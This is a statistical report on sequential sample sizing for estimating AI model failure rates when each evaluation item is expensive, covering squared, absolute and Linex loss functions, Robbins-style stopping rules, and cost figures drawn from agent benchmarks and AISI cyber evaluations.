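# Sequential sample sizing for estimating AI model failure rates when each evaluation item is costly

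## What is being estimated, and what each item costs

Sequential sample sizing is a branch of statistics that deals with deciding how many observations to collect while collecting them. The investigator estimates how variable the observations are from the results so far, and stops or continues accordingly, instead of having to guess the variability in advance. Statisticians have studied such procedures since the 1940s. They are relevant to AI evaluation because evaluators often want to know how often a model fails, and each further test can cost from a fraction of a cent to several hundred dollars.

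Statisticians call the standard form of the problem minimum-risk point estimation. A loss function assigns a penalty to the gap between the estimate and the true value, and the risk is the expected sum of that penalty and the cost of testing. More tests reduce the expected penalty but increase the testing cost, so some number of tests minimizes the risk. The evaluator could easily calculate that number if they knew the variance of the results, but it is unknown at the start.

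### Failure rates and their variance

An item is one test case, which the evaluator runs on the model once and grades once. It might be a broken program for an agent (a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the output) to repair, or a request to a chatbot for dangerous instructions. The evaluator records the result X as 1 if the model fails and 0 if it passes. Completing a simulated cyberattack can count as a pass if the evaluator is measuring skill at the task, or as a failure if the evaluator is measuring safety, but the arithmetic is the same under either definition.

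The failure rate p is the probability that the model fails on an item drawn at random from a stated population. The population must be stated because a 10% failure rate on one collection of requests does not determine the rate on another. After n items, the natural estimate of p is the sample mean, which is the number of failures divided by n.

The variance of a single result is its average squared distance from p. Since X is either 0 or 1, X² equals X, so the average of X² is also p, and therefore

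Var(X) = E(X²) − [E(X)]² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. The standard error of the sample mean is σ/√n, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically be from p if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with new, independent items. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many items.

The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), so it depends only on the failure rate p. It is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%, so 100 items give standard errors of 5, 3 and about 1 percentage points. With most other measurements, the variance can be known when the mean is not. An engineer who weighs castings, for example, may know from long experience how much the weights scatter but not know this week's average. An evaluator can't know the variance of pass-or-fail results before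 estimating the failure rate, because the variance would already reveal that rate or, at worst, narrow it to two candidates, p and 1 − p.

### What one more item costs

Short exercises and software repair tasks are cheap enough that an evaluator can afford to be careless about sample size. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle private information when several people use them, one run of a scenario costs about $0.24, including grading. In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents keep track of what others know, a run costs between $0.002 and $0.256 depending on the model. Software repair costs somewhat more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $715 to $935 ($1.43 to $1.87 an item) for one pass of a frontier model over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues.

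Long tasks can be expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 command-line tasks. The average cost per task was $48.41, with model averages ranging from $3.71 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $397.16 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about $30,581 for one pass over the suite with Astra. Cost grows faster than running time because an agent resends its entire growing history to the model at every step, and the third hour alone accounted for 51% of the spending. Failures also cost more than successes. Astra averaged $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task. These figures use list prices without the discount that providers give for text they have already processed, so actual bills may be lower.

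Research tasks fall in a similar range. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, allowing 2 to 12 hours for each. Mean costs per task ranged from $3.9 to $89.9, again without discounts, and the whole study used about $100,000 of model time. Safety evaluations can be cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, reports that running a cyber task with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) costs around $10 on average, with a maximum below $60.

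The cost of an item depends on the software around the model as well as the model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) projected that the same machine-learning job on the same model would cost $0.08 a run through one agent program and $1.86 through another, mostly because the first made far better use of the provider's discount. An evaluator who plans with a figure from a different set-up may therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty.

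Grading an item can cost more than running it. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and grades the results on 8,316 criteria in total. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an attempt at one paper costs about $400, and grading it with a small model adds $66. Using a stronger model would raise the grading cost to about $830 per paper, roughly twice the cost of the attempt. These figures exclude human grading. In a hypothetical case, a specialist paid $150 an hour who spends twenty minutes on a transcript would add $50.

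Building the items also costs money. Barber and Denain collected prices for Epoch AI, a research organisation, from 18 people who make or buy the environments in which agents act. Most put a single task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Buyers mostly want these for training and only sometimes for testing, so the prices are only a rough guide to what evaluation items cost. Automation can greatly reduce the cost. A finished task in *EnactToM* cost $9.70, although the pipeline made about thirteen candidates for each one that passed its checks.

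Which of these sums belong in the cost of an item, c, depends on the decision at hand. If a thousand finished tasks are waiting, the evaluator has already paid to build them, and c is the cost of running and grading one more. If the tasks have run out, c also includes the cost of writing the next one. The rest of this report uses a hypothetical cost of $100 per item, half for model time and half for twenty minutes of a specialist's time.

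### What ten attempts leave open

Samples tend to be small when each item is expensive. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

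The sample mean is 30%. If the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Its ends have a direct meaning. At a true rate of 6.7%, three or more completions in ten attempts would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and at 65.3% three or fewer would be just as rare. An attack that works one time in fifteen and an attack that works two times in three are both compatible with what AISI saw. (These were repeated runs of a single test case, so the rate concerns that case and no wider population.)

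Such numbers are hard to compare. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. The true completion rate may have doubled, since the earlier version solved it in 3 of 10. But if the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would divide the nine completions at least this unevenly 37% of the time. The results for four older models in the April comparison are even weaker evidence. Each model had only five attempts at the full token budget and completed none, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 52%.

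AISI's main finding was that a model could complete the attack, and one completion is enough to establish that. The sample is too small only for estimating the rate. Estimating a rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 81 attempts, and to within 5 points about 323. At the illustrative price of $100 per item, those would cost $8,100 and $32,300.

Comparing two systems takes a similar number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran pairings of agent and model 52 times each under fixed settings and found that comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. They estimate that reliably telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They measured a continuous score on one task, but pass-or-fail comparisons have the same difficulty.

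### A sample size that depends on the answer

Fixed numbers of runs are nevertheless common in the evaluation of language models, as Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, points out. What goes wrong with them is easiest to see when the loss grows with the square of the error. Hu and Zhuang (2022), in *A Broad and General Sequential Sampling Scheme*, give the best number of items for that case as

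n* = σ√(A/c),

where A converts squared error into money. They work with normally distributed data (the bell curve), though this step needs only the fact that the squared standard error is σ²/n. The cost c is known and the evaluator chooses A. That leaves σ, and for a failure rate σ is √(p(1 − p)), which contains the very quantity that the evaluation is meant to find. To choose the sample size one needs the variance, and to learn the variance one needs a sample.

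As the failure rate rises from 1% to 50%, σ rises from about 0.1 to 0.5, so n* rises fivefold. In Hu and Zhuang's set-up, a fixed sample of n items has a risk of ½(n/n* + n*/n) times the minimum. Planning for a 50% failure rate when the true rate is 1% therefore gives about 2.6 times the minimum risk, mostly from unnecessary tests. If the evaluator plans for 1% and the true rate is 50%, the multiple is the same, but most of the risk comes from estimation error. A compromise sample size can keep the risk to about 1.34 times the minimum at either extreme. But no single n is best at both, and Hu and Zhuang state more generally that no fixed sample size attains the minimum risk when σ is unknown.

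Charles Stein gave a first solution in 1945. He used the variance of an initial sample to set the size of a second, so that the final confidence interval for a normal mean had a width chosen beforehand, whatever the true variance was. The method works because the sample variance of normal data is independent of the sample mean, so the variance carries no information about the error in the mean. (Pass-or-fail results lack this property because both quantities are computed from the same count of failures.) In 1959 Herbert Robbins considered the risk instead of the interval's width. In the procedure that Hu and Zhuang trace to him, the investigator takes a small pilot sample, then adds one observation at a time, re-estimates σ after each, and stops as soon as the sample is as large as the formula requires for the current estimate. The investigator fixes this stopping rule in advance, but the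 sample size is random.

### Three aims that need different rules

An evaluator may want to estimate a failure rate at the least total cost, to know it to a stated precision, or to decide whether it exceeds a limit. Robbins addressed the first problem and Stein the second. A sampling rule that is right for one of these aims can be quite wrong for another.

The number of items needed to reach a given precision does not depend on the price of an item. Estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 385 items if the rate is 50% and 139 if it is 10%, by the usual approximation, whether each item costs ten cents or a thousand dollars. If the budget cannot cover that many, the precision target gives no basis for deciding what to give up. The number needed is proportional to the variance, so it grows about 25-fold between a 1% rate and a 50% rate, while the minimum-risk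 number, which is proportional to the square root of the variance, grows fivefold. The tool that Pilditch describes for AI evaluations can use a precision target, stopping once an interval for the model's performance is narrower than a width the user sets.

Testing whether a failure rate exceeds a limit often takes far fewer items than estimating the rate. Suppose a developer has promised a failure rate of at most 5%, and the model fails the first three items. If the promise held, that would happen at most once in 8,000 times. A sequential test, of the sort Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, could reasonably stop there and reject the claim, provided the evaluator had set the rule beforehand. But the result is nearly useless as an estimate, because the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 29% to 100%. The test stops early when the rate is far from the limit, so it collects too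 few items to measure the gap precisely.

Minimum-risk estimation is most similar to estimation to a stated precision, because both produce an estimate of the rate, but they differ over when to stop testing items. Instead of a width or a limit, the evaluator has to supply the cost of an error of a given size, which neither of the other aims requires.

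## Choosing a loss function and pricing errors against items

The harm an error causes depends on its size and often on its direction. If a model fails on 10% of requests, a report of 5% may lead a developer to release it too early, while a report of 15% may only cause a delay. Statisticians have found the best number of items for three standard loss functions. Squared-error loss is proportional to the square of the error, absolute-error loss is proportional to its size, and Linex loss rises much faster for errors in one direction than in the other. The calculations treat σ as known, and stopping rules replace it with a running estimate.

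The following example compares the three losses using invented prices, chosen so that all three require nearly the same number of items and their differences in shape are easier to see. An item again costs $100, and the true failure rate is 10%, so σ = 0.3. Under absolute-error loss, each percentage point of error costs $5,000, or $500,000 per unit of error (the whole distance from 0 to 1). Under squared-error loss, the weight is $5.76 million, so a five-point error costs 5.76 million × 0.05² = $14,400. The Linex loss uses a = −50 and b = $4,608.

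### Squared error

The expected squared error of the sample mean is σ²/n, so with weight A the risk of testing n items is

R(n) = Aσ²/n + cn.

This is smallest where one more item saves exactly what it costs. Setting the derivative −Aσ²/n² + c to zero gives n² = Aσ²/c, and so the formula already given,

n* = σ√(A/c).

With squared-error loss, the expected penalty for error at the optimal sample size n* is Aσ²/n*. This equals the testing cost, cn*, so the minimum risk is 2cn*.

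In the example, n* = 0.3 × √57,600 = 72, and the minimum risk is $14,400, half of which is the cost of testing. Each item costs $100. The 72nd lowers the expected penalty by about $101, and a 73rd would lower it by about $99.

### Absolute error

According to Hu and Zhuang, Robbins's 1959 paper used absolute error. The calculation needs the average size of the error, whichever direction it takes. When n is reasonably large, the error of the sample mean is close to normally distributed with standard deviation σ/√n, and the average size of such an error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The risk is then

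R(n) = Aσ√(2/(πn)) + cn.

The derivative is zero when n^(3/2) = Aσ/(c√(2π)), which gives

n* = (Aσ/(c√(2π)))^(2/3).

At n*, the expected penalty is 2cn*, twice the testing cost, so the minimum risk is 3cn*. In the example, n* is about 71, so testing costs about $7,100 and the expected penalty is about $14,200, for a total of about $21,300. The normal approximation is close here. With 71 items and a failure rate of 10%, it gives an average error of 2.84 percentage points, compared with an exact value of 2.83.

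The $21,300 is larger than the $14,400 under squared error only because the two losses assign different dollar costs to the same errors, so a lower minimum risk is not a reason to choose one loss function over another.

The choice of loss function does affect how quickly n* falls as items become more expensive. n* is proportional to 1/√c under squared error and to 1/c^(2/3) under absolute error, so it falls faster under absolute error. At $10 an item, roughly what AISI pays to run a cyber task, n* in the example would be about 228 under squared error and 330 under absolute error. At $397, the average cost of a task for GPT-6 Astra in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, it would be 36 under squared error and 28 under absolute error.

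The two also differ in how much they depend on the unknown σ. Between failure rates of 1% and 50%, the fivefold rise in n* under squared error is from 24 to 120 items, while under absolute error n* rises only from 34 to 100. A poor guess at the failure rate therefore does less damage to the plan if the loss is absolute. (The figures for 1% are formal, because a sample of 24 or 34 items would usually contain no failure at all.)

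Both losses belong to a family in which the penalty is A|error|^r and r can be any positive power. Chaturvedi (1988), in *On Sequential Procedures for the Point Estimation of the Mean*, analyses stopping rules that Starr developed for this family in 1966. If k is the average of the r-th power of the absolute value of a standard normal variable, the best sample size at a constant cost per item is

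n* = (rAkσ^r/(2c))^(2/(r+2)),

and the minimum risk is (1 + 2/r)cn*. Setting r to 2 or 1 recovers the results above. With higher powers, the evaluator spends more of the total on testing. At r = 4, for instance, the expected penalty is only half the testing cost. Chaturvedi also lets the cost of sampling be cn^t. A power t below 1 would suit a supplier who gives volume discounts, and a power above 1 would suit a project that has to pay more and more for scarce graders. Khariton and Mukhopadhyay (2024) extend results on such stopping rules to data whose distribution is unspecified, under certain conditions on its moments.

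### When underestimates cost more

Neither squared nor absolute error distinguishes an estimate that is too low from one that is too high. Hal Varian addressed this in 1975, in work on property-tax assessment. An assessor who values a house too low loses some tax, roughly in proportion to the mistake, but an assessor who values it too high may face an appeal that costs far more. His loss function, called Linex for "linear-exponential", is

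b[exp(aΔ) − aΔ − 1],

where Δ is the estimate minus the truth. The constant b is positive and sets the scale in money, while a sets the direction and strength of the asymmetry. If a is negative, an estimate that is too low makes aΔ positive and the exponential term takes over. If the estimate is too high, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the loss grows almost linearly. An assessor would want a positive a, and an evaluator who worries about missing failures would want a negative one.

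The constructed prices give these costs for errors of different sizes:

| Size of error | Absolute | Squared | Linex, estimate too low | Linex, estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $5,000 | $576 | $685 | $491 |
| 5 points | $25,000 | $14,400 | $40,000 | $7,300 |
| 10 points | $50,000 | $57,600 | $656,000 | $18,500 |

For small errors, the Linex loss is close to squared-error loss with weight a²b/2, which is $5.76 million here. An underestimate of five points costs about five and a half times as much as an overestimate of the same size, and at ten points the ratio is about 36.

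An evaluator with these losses should report something higher than the sample mean, because the occasional large underestimate is so expensive. The size of the adjustment follows from a short calculation. Suppose the estimate is the sample mean plus a fixed shift d. If the sample mean is normally distributed, the average of exp(aΔ) is exp(ad + a²σ²/(2n)), and the average of Δ is d. The expected loss is therefore

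b[exp(ad + a²σ²/(2n)) − ad − 1].

Its derivative with respect to d is zero when the exponent is zero, so d = −aσ²/(2n). The best estimate is

sample mean − aσ²/(2n),

which lies above the sample mean when a is negative. Arnold Zellner showed in 1986 that this estimate has a lower risk than the sample mean whatever the true mean is. Takada and Nagao (2004), in *Asymptotic Improvement of the Sample Mean Vector for Sequential Point Estimation*, note that he also proved that the sample mean can be bettered when the variance is unknown. The shift then uses the sample variance in place of σ².

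With the shift in place, the expected loss reduces to a²bσ²/(2n). This has the same form as under squared error, with a²b/2 as the weight, so

n* = |a|σ√(b/(2c)),

and the minimum risk is again 2cn*. In the example n* is 50 × 0.3 × √23.04 = 72, and the minimum risk is $14,400. The shift is 50 × 0.09/144 = 0.03125, or about 3.1 percentage points. An evaluator who saw seven failures in 72 items would have a sample mean of 9.7% and a shifted estimate of 12.8%. The shifted figure is suited to one set of prices, and a reader with other prices needs the raw count to work out their own.

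### Leaving out the shift

Many evaluators would be uncomfortable publishing a failure rate higher than the one they observed. They can report the sample mean and guard against underestimates by testing more items, at a higher cost. The expected Linex loss of the sample mean is b[exp(a²σ²/(2n)) − 1]. Adding $100 per item and minimizing the sum numerically gives about 117 items and a risk near $19,100, compared with 72 items and $14,400 for the shifted estimate. Reporting the sample mean after testing only 72 items raises the risk to about $24,600.

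The normal approximation exaggerates these differences somewhat because it allows estimates far below the true rate, including impossible ones below zero, and Linex loss penalizes those errors most heavily. Under the binomial distribution, which is exact for a count of independent failures, the best sample size for the unshifted mean is about 102 items, with a risk of about $17,700. At 72 items, the best shift is 2.6 points instead of 3.1, with a risk of about $13,200. The unshifted mean would have a risk of $19,500 at that size, so leaving out the shift still doubles the expected loss from error.

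In other applications the shift hardly matters. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, found that a seller's agent who ignored it would raise the expected Linex loss by only about 1%. The size of the effect depends on the product of |a| and the standard error of the estimate. In their housing data this product was about 0.18, so the loss was nearly symmetric over the range of likely errors. In the example it is 50 × 0.035, or about 1.8, and a typical error falls well into the exponential part of the curve. An evaluator can calculate this product in advance to see whether the shift matters.

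Approximations that assume very cheap items can mislead for the same reason. Takada and Nagao show that, as the cost of an item tends to zero, a sequential procedure that reports the raw mean has an extra risk of a²σ²/4 times that cost. In the example, this approximation gives about $5,600, but the full normal formula at 72 items gives about $10,200 because |a| times the standard error is still large at $100 per item.

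Getting the sign of a wrong is worse than leaving out the shift. If the evaluator moved the estimate down by 3.1 points, the risk at 72 items would be about $76,000, even by the binomial calculation. This mistake is easy to make because publications on Linex write the formula in different ways. Cain and Janssen, for instance, subtract the prediction from the true price and put a minus sign in the exponent. This matches Varian's formula above only if the reader adopts both changes.

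A simpler asymmetric loss has two straight lines of different slope, one for underestimates and one for overestimates. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) uses this linear-linear loss for errors measured relative to p, but it also works for ordinary errors. The best shift from the sample mean is then a fixed number of standard errors, which Cain and Janssen calculated as 0.967 when one slope is five times the other. If an overestimate costs $5,000 per point, as before, and an underestimate costs $25,000, the evaluator should test about 108 items and add 2.8 points to the sample mean. An underestimate of ten points would cost $250,000, compared with $656,000 under Linex. The linear loss may be easier to defend if nobody believes that the damage grows exponentially.

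### How much a wrong sample size costs

None of these formulas needs to be followed exactly, because the risk changes slowly near its minimum. Let x be the number of items tested divided by n*. The multiple given earlier for squared error, ½(x + 1/x) times the minimum risk, also holds for Linex loss with the shifted estimate. Under absolute error the risk is (x + 2/√x)/3 times the minimum. The table shows the increase over the minimum risk:

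| Items tested | Squared error, or Linex with the shift | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of n* | 113% | 42% |
| Half of n* | 25% | 11% |
| Twice n* | 25% | 14% |
| Four times n* | 113% | 67% |

With squared-error loss in the example, stopping at either 36 or 144 items would raise the risk from $14,400 to $18,000. Stopping at 65 would add less than 1% to the $14,400.

By the same arithmetic, a badly chosen weight does limited damage. Under squared error, n* is proportional to √A, so an evaluator who sets A at four times its proper value tests twice as many items as necessary and raises the risk by 25%. A weight that is wrong by a factor of two, in either direction, raises the risk by about 6%. Absolute-error loss is equally insensitive to the weight. A must be wrong by a factor of about 2.8 before n* doubles or halves, which raises the risk by only 11% to 14%. But a weight that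 is wrong by a factor of ten raises the risk by 74% under squared error. Under absolute error, it raises the risk by 51% if the weight is too low and 86% if it is too high.

A poorly chosen sample size adds more to the risk under unshifted Linex loss. By the binomial calculation, testing half the best number of items adds about 46%, and testing twice that number adds about 33%. An evaluator who reports the raw mean under such a loss is therefore safer testing too many items than too few.

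### Deriving the weights from a decision

An estimation error causes a loss only if somebody acts on the estimate. The weight A should therefore cover only the harm that a more accurate estimate would have avoided. If the developer would release the model at any failure rate, an error in the estimate causes no loss, however harmful the model's failures are, and the release decision gives no reason to pay for the evaluation. To find the weights, an evaluator can ask what the decision-maker would do with an estimate that was wrong by a given amount, and what would follow.

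Absolute-error loss suits decisions about how much of something to provide. Suppose a company expects a model to handle 50,000 requests before the next evaluation, and hires staff to deal with the failures it predicts. If the estimated failure rate is one percentage point too low, there are 500 more failures than the staff can handle. If it is one point too high, the company pays for staff to handle 500 failures that never occur. At a cost of $10 per failure in both cases, the error costs $5,000. The weight on the absolute error is the number of requests times the cost of being wrong about one of them, or 50,000 × $10 = $500,000.

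Squared-error loss can arise from a release decision. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the estimated failure rate is below a limit. An error then matters only if the limit falls between the estimate and the true rate. Suppose also that a wrong decision causes a loss of D times the distance between the true rate and the limit, and let f be the prior probability density of true rates near the limit. An error of size Δ reverses the decision when the true rate is within Δ of the limit and the error is toward the limit. This has probability fΔ, and the average distance from the limit in these cases is Δ/2. The expected loss is therefore DfΔ²/2, which is AΔ² with A = Df/2.

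Suppose the developer considers every rate from 0 to 20% equally likely, which makes f equal to 5. Releasing a model one percentage point above the limit costs a net $23,040, and so does withholding a model one percentage point below it. Then D is $2.304 million per unit and A is $5.76 million, the weight used above. A squared penalty can be reasonable even though the harm grows only in proportion to the failure rate, because small errors rarely change the decision, and when they do, the model is close to the limit and the wrong choice does little damage.

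Releasing a dangerous model may well be worse than delaying a safe one. An asymmetric quadratic loss can reflect this by weighting underestimates of the failure rate more heavily than overestimates. If the weight is five times as large, Cain and Janssen's table gives a shift in the estimate of 0.636 standard errors and an expected loss 2.05 times what it would be if the smaller weight applied to both kinds of error. With a smaller weight of $5.76 million, the best number of items rises from 72 to about 103.

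Linex loss has two constants, a and b, so the evaluator needs two prices to set them. The evaluator can ask the decision-maker what an underestimate of five points would cost and what an overestimate of the same size would cost. The ratio of the first cost to the second depends only on |a| × 0.05. It is about 2 when this product is 1, about 3.9 when it is 2, and about 7.8 when it is 3. If the answers are $40,000 and $7,300, the ratio is 5.5, so the product is 2.5 and |a| is 50. Dividing $40,000 by exp(2.5) − 2.5 − 1, or 8.68, then gives b as about $4,600. As a check, the evaluator can ask whether an underestimate of ten points would cost $656,000, as these constants imply. A decision-maker who finds that figure absurd should use a different loss function.

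Cain and Janssen did something similar with a real estate agent, whose valuations lead to losses if they are too high or too low. They discussed hypothetical cases with the agent and fitted three curves to the suggested losses by least squares. The linear-linear curve put the loss at $0.99 for each dollar of underestimate and $1.47 for each dollar of overestimate. For a typical house with a predicted price of $111,195, it lowered the best valuation by $2,030. The asymmetric quadratic curve lowered it by $1,211, and the Linex curve by $740. The agent found all the adjustments plausible, although those from the quadratic and Linex curves seemed somewhat small.

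The three curves came from one person's answers, yet they gave shifts that differed by a factor of nearly three. The form of the loss function is therefore an assumption that affects the results, and an evaluator should calculate the sample size and the shift under more than one form. The agent approved all three curves, which is only weak evidence for any one of them.

If the loss curve has no convenient formula, the evaluator can simulate samples of several sizes, average the loss at each, add the testing cost and choose the size with the smallest total. *Optimal sample size for the Birnbaum-Saunders distribution under a decision-theoretic approach* (2020) does this for a distribution that engineers use for the lifetimes of materials, and fits a curve through the simulated results. Its method is Bayesian, so it averages over a prior distribution for the unknown quantity instead of assuming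 that σ is known. If the evaluator in the example considers every failure rate from 0 to 20% equally likely, the average variance is 0.0867, and the best fixed number of items under squared error is about 71. This number is good on average but too large if the true rate is 1%.

### Harm without an agreed price

People often object that some harms have no price. An evaluator may know what an hour of a specialist's time costs, but not what price to put on underestimating how often a model helps someone build a weapon. Any figure might look arbitrary or even offensive, and the people who would suffer the harm usually have no say in it.

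Choosing a fixed sample size or a target interval width already implies a price for errors. Under squared error, an evaluator who chooses n items acts as if the price per unit of squared error, A, were cn²/σ², where c is the cost per item and σ² is the variance of a single item's outcome. With $100 items and a failure rate of 10%, choosing ten items implies that an error of five percentage points costs only $278. Choosing 100 items implies about $27,800, and choosing 1,000 implies about $2.8 million. An evaluator who thinks $278 is far too little for an error of that size in a dangerous-capability test has a reason to run more than ten items, even without knowing the right price.

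Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, make a related argument about choosing the best of several alternatives by simulation or experiment. They note that most procedures fix either the probability of a correct choice or the budget, and they question whether the permitted error probability should be the same when an observation costs $0.0001 as when it costs $100,000. They propose minimizing the expected sum of the sampling cost and the loss from a wrong choice, so that the price of an observation and the size of that loss determine both the error probability and the budget. The argument for putting sampling cost and error loss on a common scale applies equally to estimation.

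Errors and items can be compared on a scale other than money. Chick and his co-authors point out that designers of a clinical trial could weigh the number of patients who receive the worse treatment during the trial against the number who would receive it later if the trial led to the wrong choice. An AI evaluator can use items as the unit instead of putting a dollar value on harm, because n* under squared error depends on A and c only through their ratio. The evaluator then has to decide how many further items would be worth testing to avoid a five-point error. An answer of 144 gives A/c = 144/0.0025 = 57,600, the ratio in the example.

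Choosing a sample size commits the evaluator to some price for errors, but it doesn't show that any particular price is right. If an evaluator stopped at ten items because the money ran out, $278 is only a lower bound on what a five-point error is worth to them, because they would have tested more if they could.

The flatness of the risk helps less when disagreement about prices is extreme than when it is moderate. Suppose that estimates of A range from $1 million to $100 million. If each item costs $100 and σ = 0.3, the best number of items ranges from 30 to 300. A compromise of 95 items would have a risk about 1.74 times the minimum at either end of the range. An evaluator facing such a wide range of prices would gain more from narrowing it than from refining the estimate of σ.

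## Testing one item at a time when the variance is unknown

Once the evaluator has settled the prices, σ is the only unknown in the formulas for n*. Purely sequential sampling replaces it with the standard deviation of the results so far, recalculated after every item. After n items with results X₁ to Xₙ and sample mean X̄, the sample standard deviation Sₙ is the square root of

Sₙ² = [(X₁ − X̄)² + … + (Xₙ − X̄)²]/(n − 1).

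The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

1. Test a pilot sample of m items, where m is at least 2.
2. Calculate Sₙ and put it in place of σ in the formula for n*. The result is the current target.
3. If the number of items tested has reached the target, stop and report the estimate.
4. Otherwise test one more item and return to step 2.

The loss function determines the target and, under Linex loss, also the estimate:

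| Loss | Stop at the first n ≥ m where | At the constructed prices | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | n ≥ Sₙ√(A/c) | n ≥ 240 × Sₙ | sample mean |
| Absolute error | n ≥ (ASₙ/(c√(2π)))^(2/3) | n ≥ (1,994.7 × Sₙ)^(2/3) | sample mean |
| Linex | n ≥ \|a\|Sₙ√(b/(2c)) | n ≥ 240 × Sₙ | sample mean − aSₙ²/(2n) |

At these prices, squared-error loss and Linex loss give the same stopping rule, so an evaluator would test the same items under either loss but report different estimates.

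Robbins's 1959 paper probably used absolute error. Hu and Zhuang name that loss in their introduction but squared error where they set out the method. The introduction is probably right, because there they summarise what Robbins did and credit later authors with the more general losses, while in the other passage they only attach his name to a squared-error formula. The difference has no practical effect, because the procedure is the same apart from the target.

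### A constructed run

In this example, a specialist scores the severity of each response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst outcome on the scale), and the evaluator wants to estimate the mean severity. The prices are those given earlier for absolute error, and the pilot sample has 10 items. All the figures are invented.

After 10 items, S is 0.35 and the target is (1,994.7 × 0.35)^(2/3), or 79, so testing continues. After 40 items, S has fallen to 0.28 and the target to 68. After 67 items, S is 0.272 and the target is about 66.5, so the evaluator stops and reports the mean of the 67 scores, having spent $6,700.

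Between the first check and the last, S fell by 22%, but the target fell by only 15%. Under squared error, the targets at the same three checks would have been 84, 67 and 65, a fall of 22%.

After 40 items, a single score changes the target sample size only slightly. If the mean so far is 0.3, a score of 1 on the next item raises the target from 68 to about 71, and a score of 0.3 lowers it to about 67. The evaluator can also calculate the maximum cost in advance. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can exceed 0.5 only slightly, so the absolute-error rule always stops by item 101 and the squared-error rule by item 121.

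### The cost of not knowing the variance

An evaluator who knew σ would test n* items and achieve the minimum risk, but one who has to estimate σ will sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late. Statisticians measure the resulting increase in risk with risk efficiency, which is the stopping rule's risk divided by the minimum risk, and regret, which is the stopping rule's risk minus the minimum risk. A rule that matched the known-variance plan would have a risk efficiency of 1 and a regret of zero.

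Both are hard to calculate in general because the number of items tested, N, is random and may be related to the error in the estimate. If samples with unusually low means also tended to have low standard deviations, the rule would stop early when the estimate was too low. The average squared error among runs that stopped at 60 items would then differ from σ²/60.

Normal data remove this difficulty. The decision to stop at n depends only on the sample standard deviations up to that point, and for normal data these are independent of the sample mean. Knowing that a run stopped at 60 items therefore reveals nothing about the error in its mean, and the average squared error of such runs is exactly σ²/60. Averaging over all the possible stopping points gives a risk under squared error of

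Aσ²E(1/N) + cE(N).

Since Aσ² equals c(n*)², subtracting the minimum risk of 2cn* leaves

regret = cE[(N − n*)²/N].

Risk efficiency is 1 plus this regret divided by 2cn*. Everything now depends on how far N strays from n*.

Hu and Zhuang collect the main theorems for normal data and squared error, which they trace to Robbins, Norman Starr and Michael Woodroofe. As c tends to 0, the average of N/n* tends to 1 if the pilot has at least two items, and risk efficiency tends to 1 if it has at least three. If the pilot has at least four, the regret divided by c tends to one half, so not knowing the variance adds about the cost of half an item to the risk.

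The half comes from the variance of N. In a normal sample of size n, Sₙ typically differs from σ by a fraction 1/√(2n). The target is proportional to Sₙ, so N has a standard deviation of about √(n*/2) and a variance of about n*/2. The regret formula roughly divides that variance by n*, which gives one half. For normal scores with σ = 0.3 in the constructed example, N would usually fall within about six items of 72, and the regret would be about $50 on a minimum risk of $14,400. A fixed plan based on double or half the true σ would add $3,600.

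Chaturvedi gives a larger figure of one whole item under squared error. His formula takes the variance of N to be n*, twice the value above. In Hu and Zhuang's simulations with n* = 100, the standard deviation of N was about 7.2. A variance of n*/2 implies √50, or about 7.1, while Chaturvedi's formula implies 10, so half an item is the better figure.

By the same reasoning, the regret under absolute error is even smaller, about c/6, or $17 in the example. This is because the target is proportional to the two-thirds power of Sₙ, which reduces the standard deviation of N to √(2n*/9), or about four items when n* is 71, and because the risk curve is flatter near its minimum.

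### Small pilots and expensive items

"As c tends to 0" describes a series of imaginary evaluations in which each item costs less than in the previous evaluation, while σ, the weight on errors A and the pilot size stay the same. The best sample size then grows without limit. Only the ratio A/c matters, so the theorems also apply when c is fixed and A grows. They describe very large evaluations and do not bound the discrepancy when n* is 70.

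The conditions on the pilot do have a direct meaning at that size. A pilot of two items can produce two nearly equal scores by chance, and the rule then stops at once with a very poor estimate. For normal data with n* = 72, the regret formula gives the expected cost of stopping at the pilot:

| Pilot size | Chance of stopping at the pilot | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2% | $5,430 |
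| 3 | 0.17% | $275 |
| 4 | 0.024% | $27 |
| 10 | about 3 in 10 million | 1 cent |

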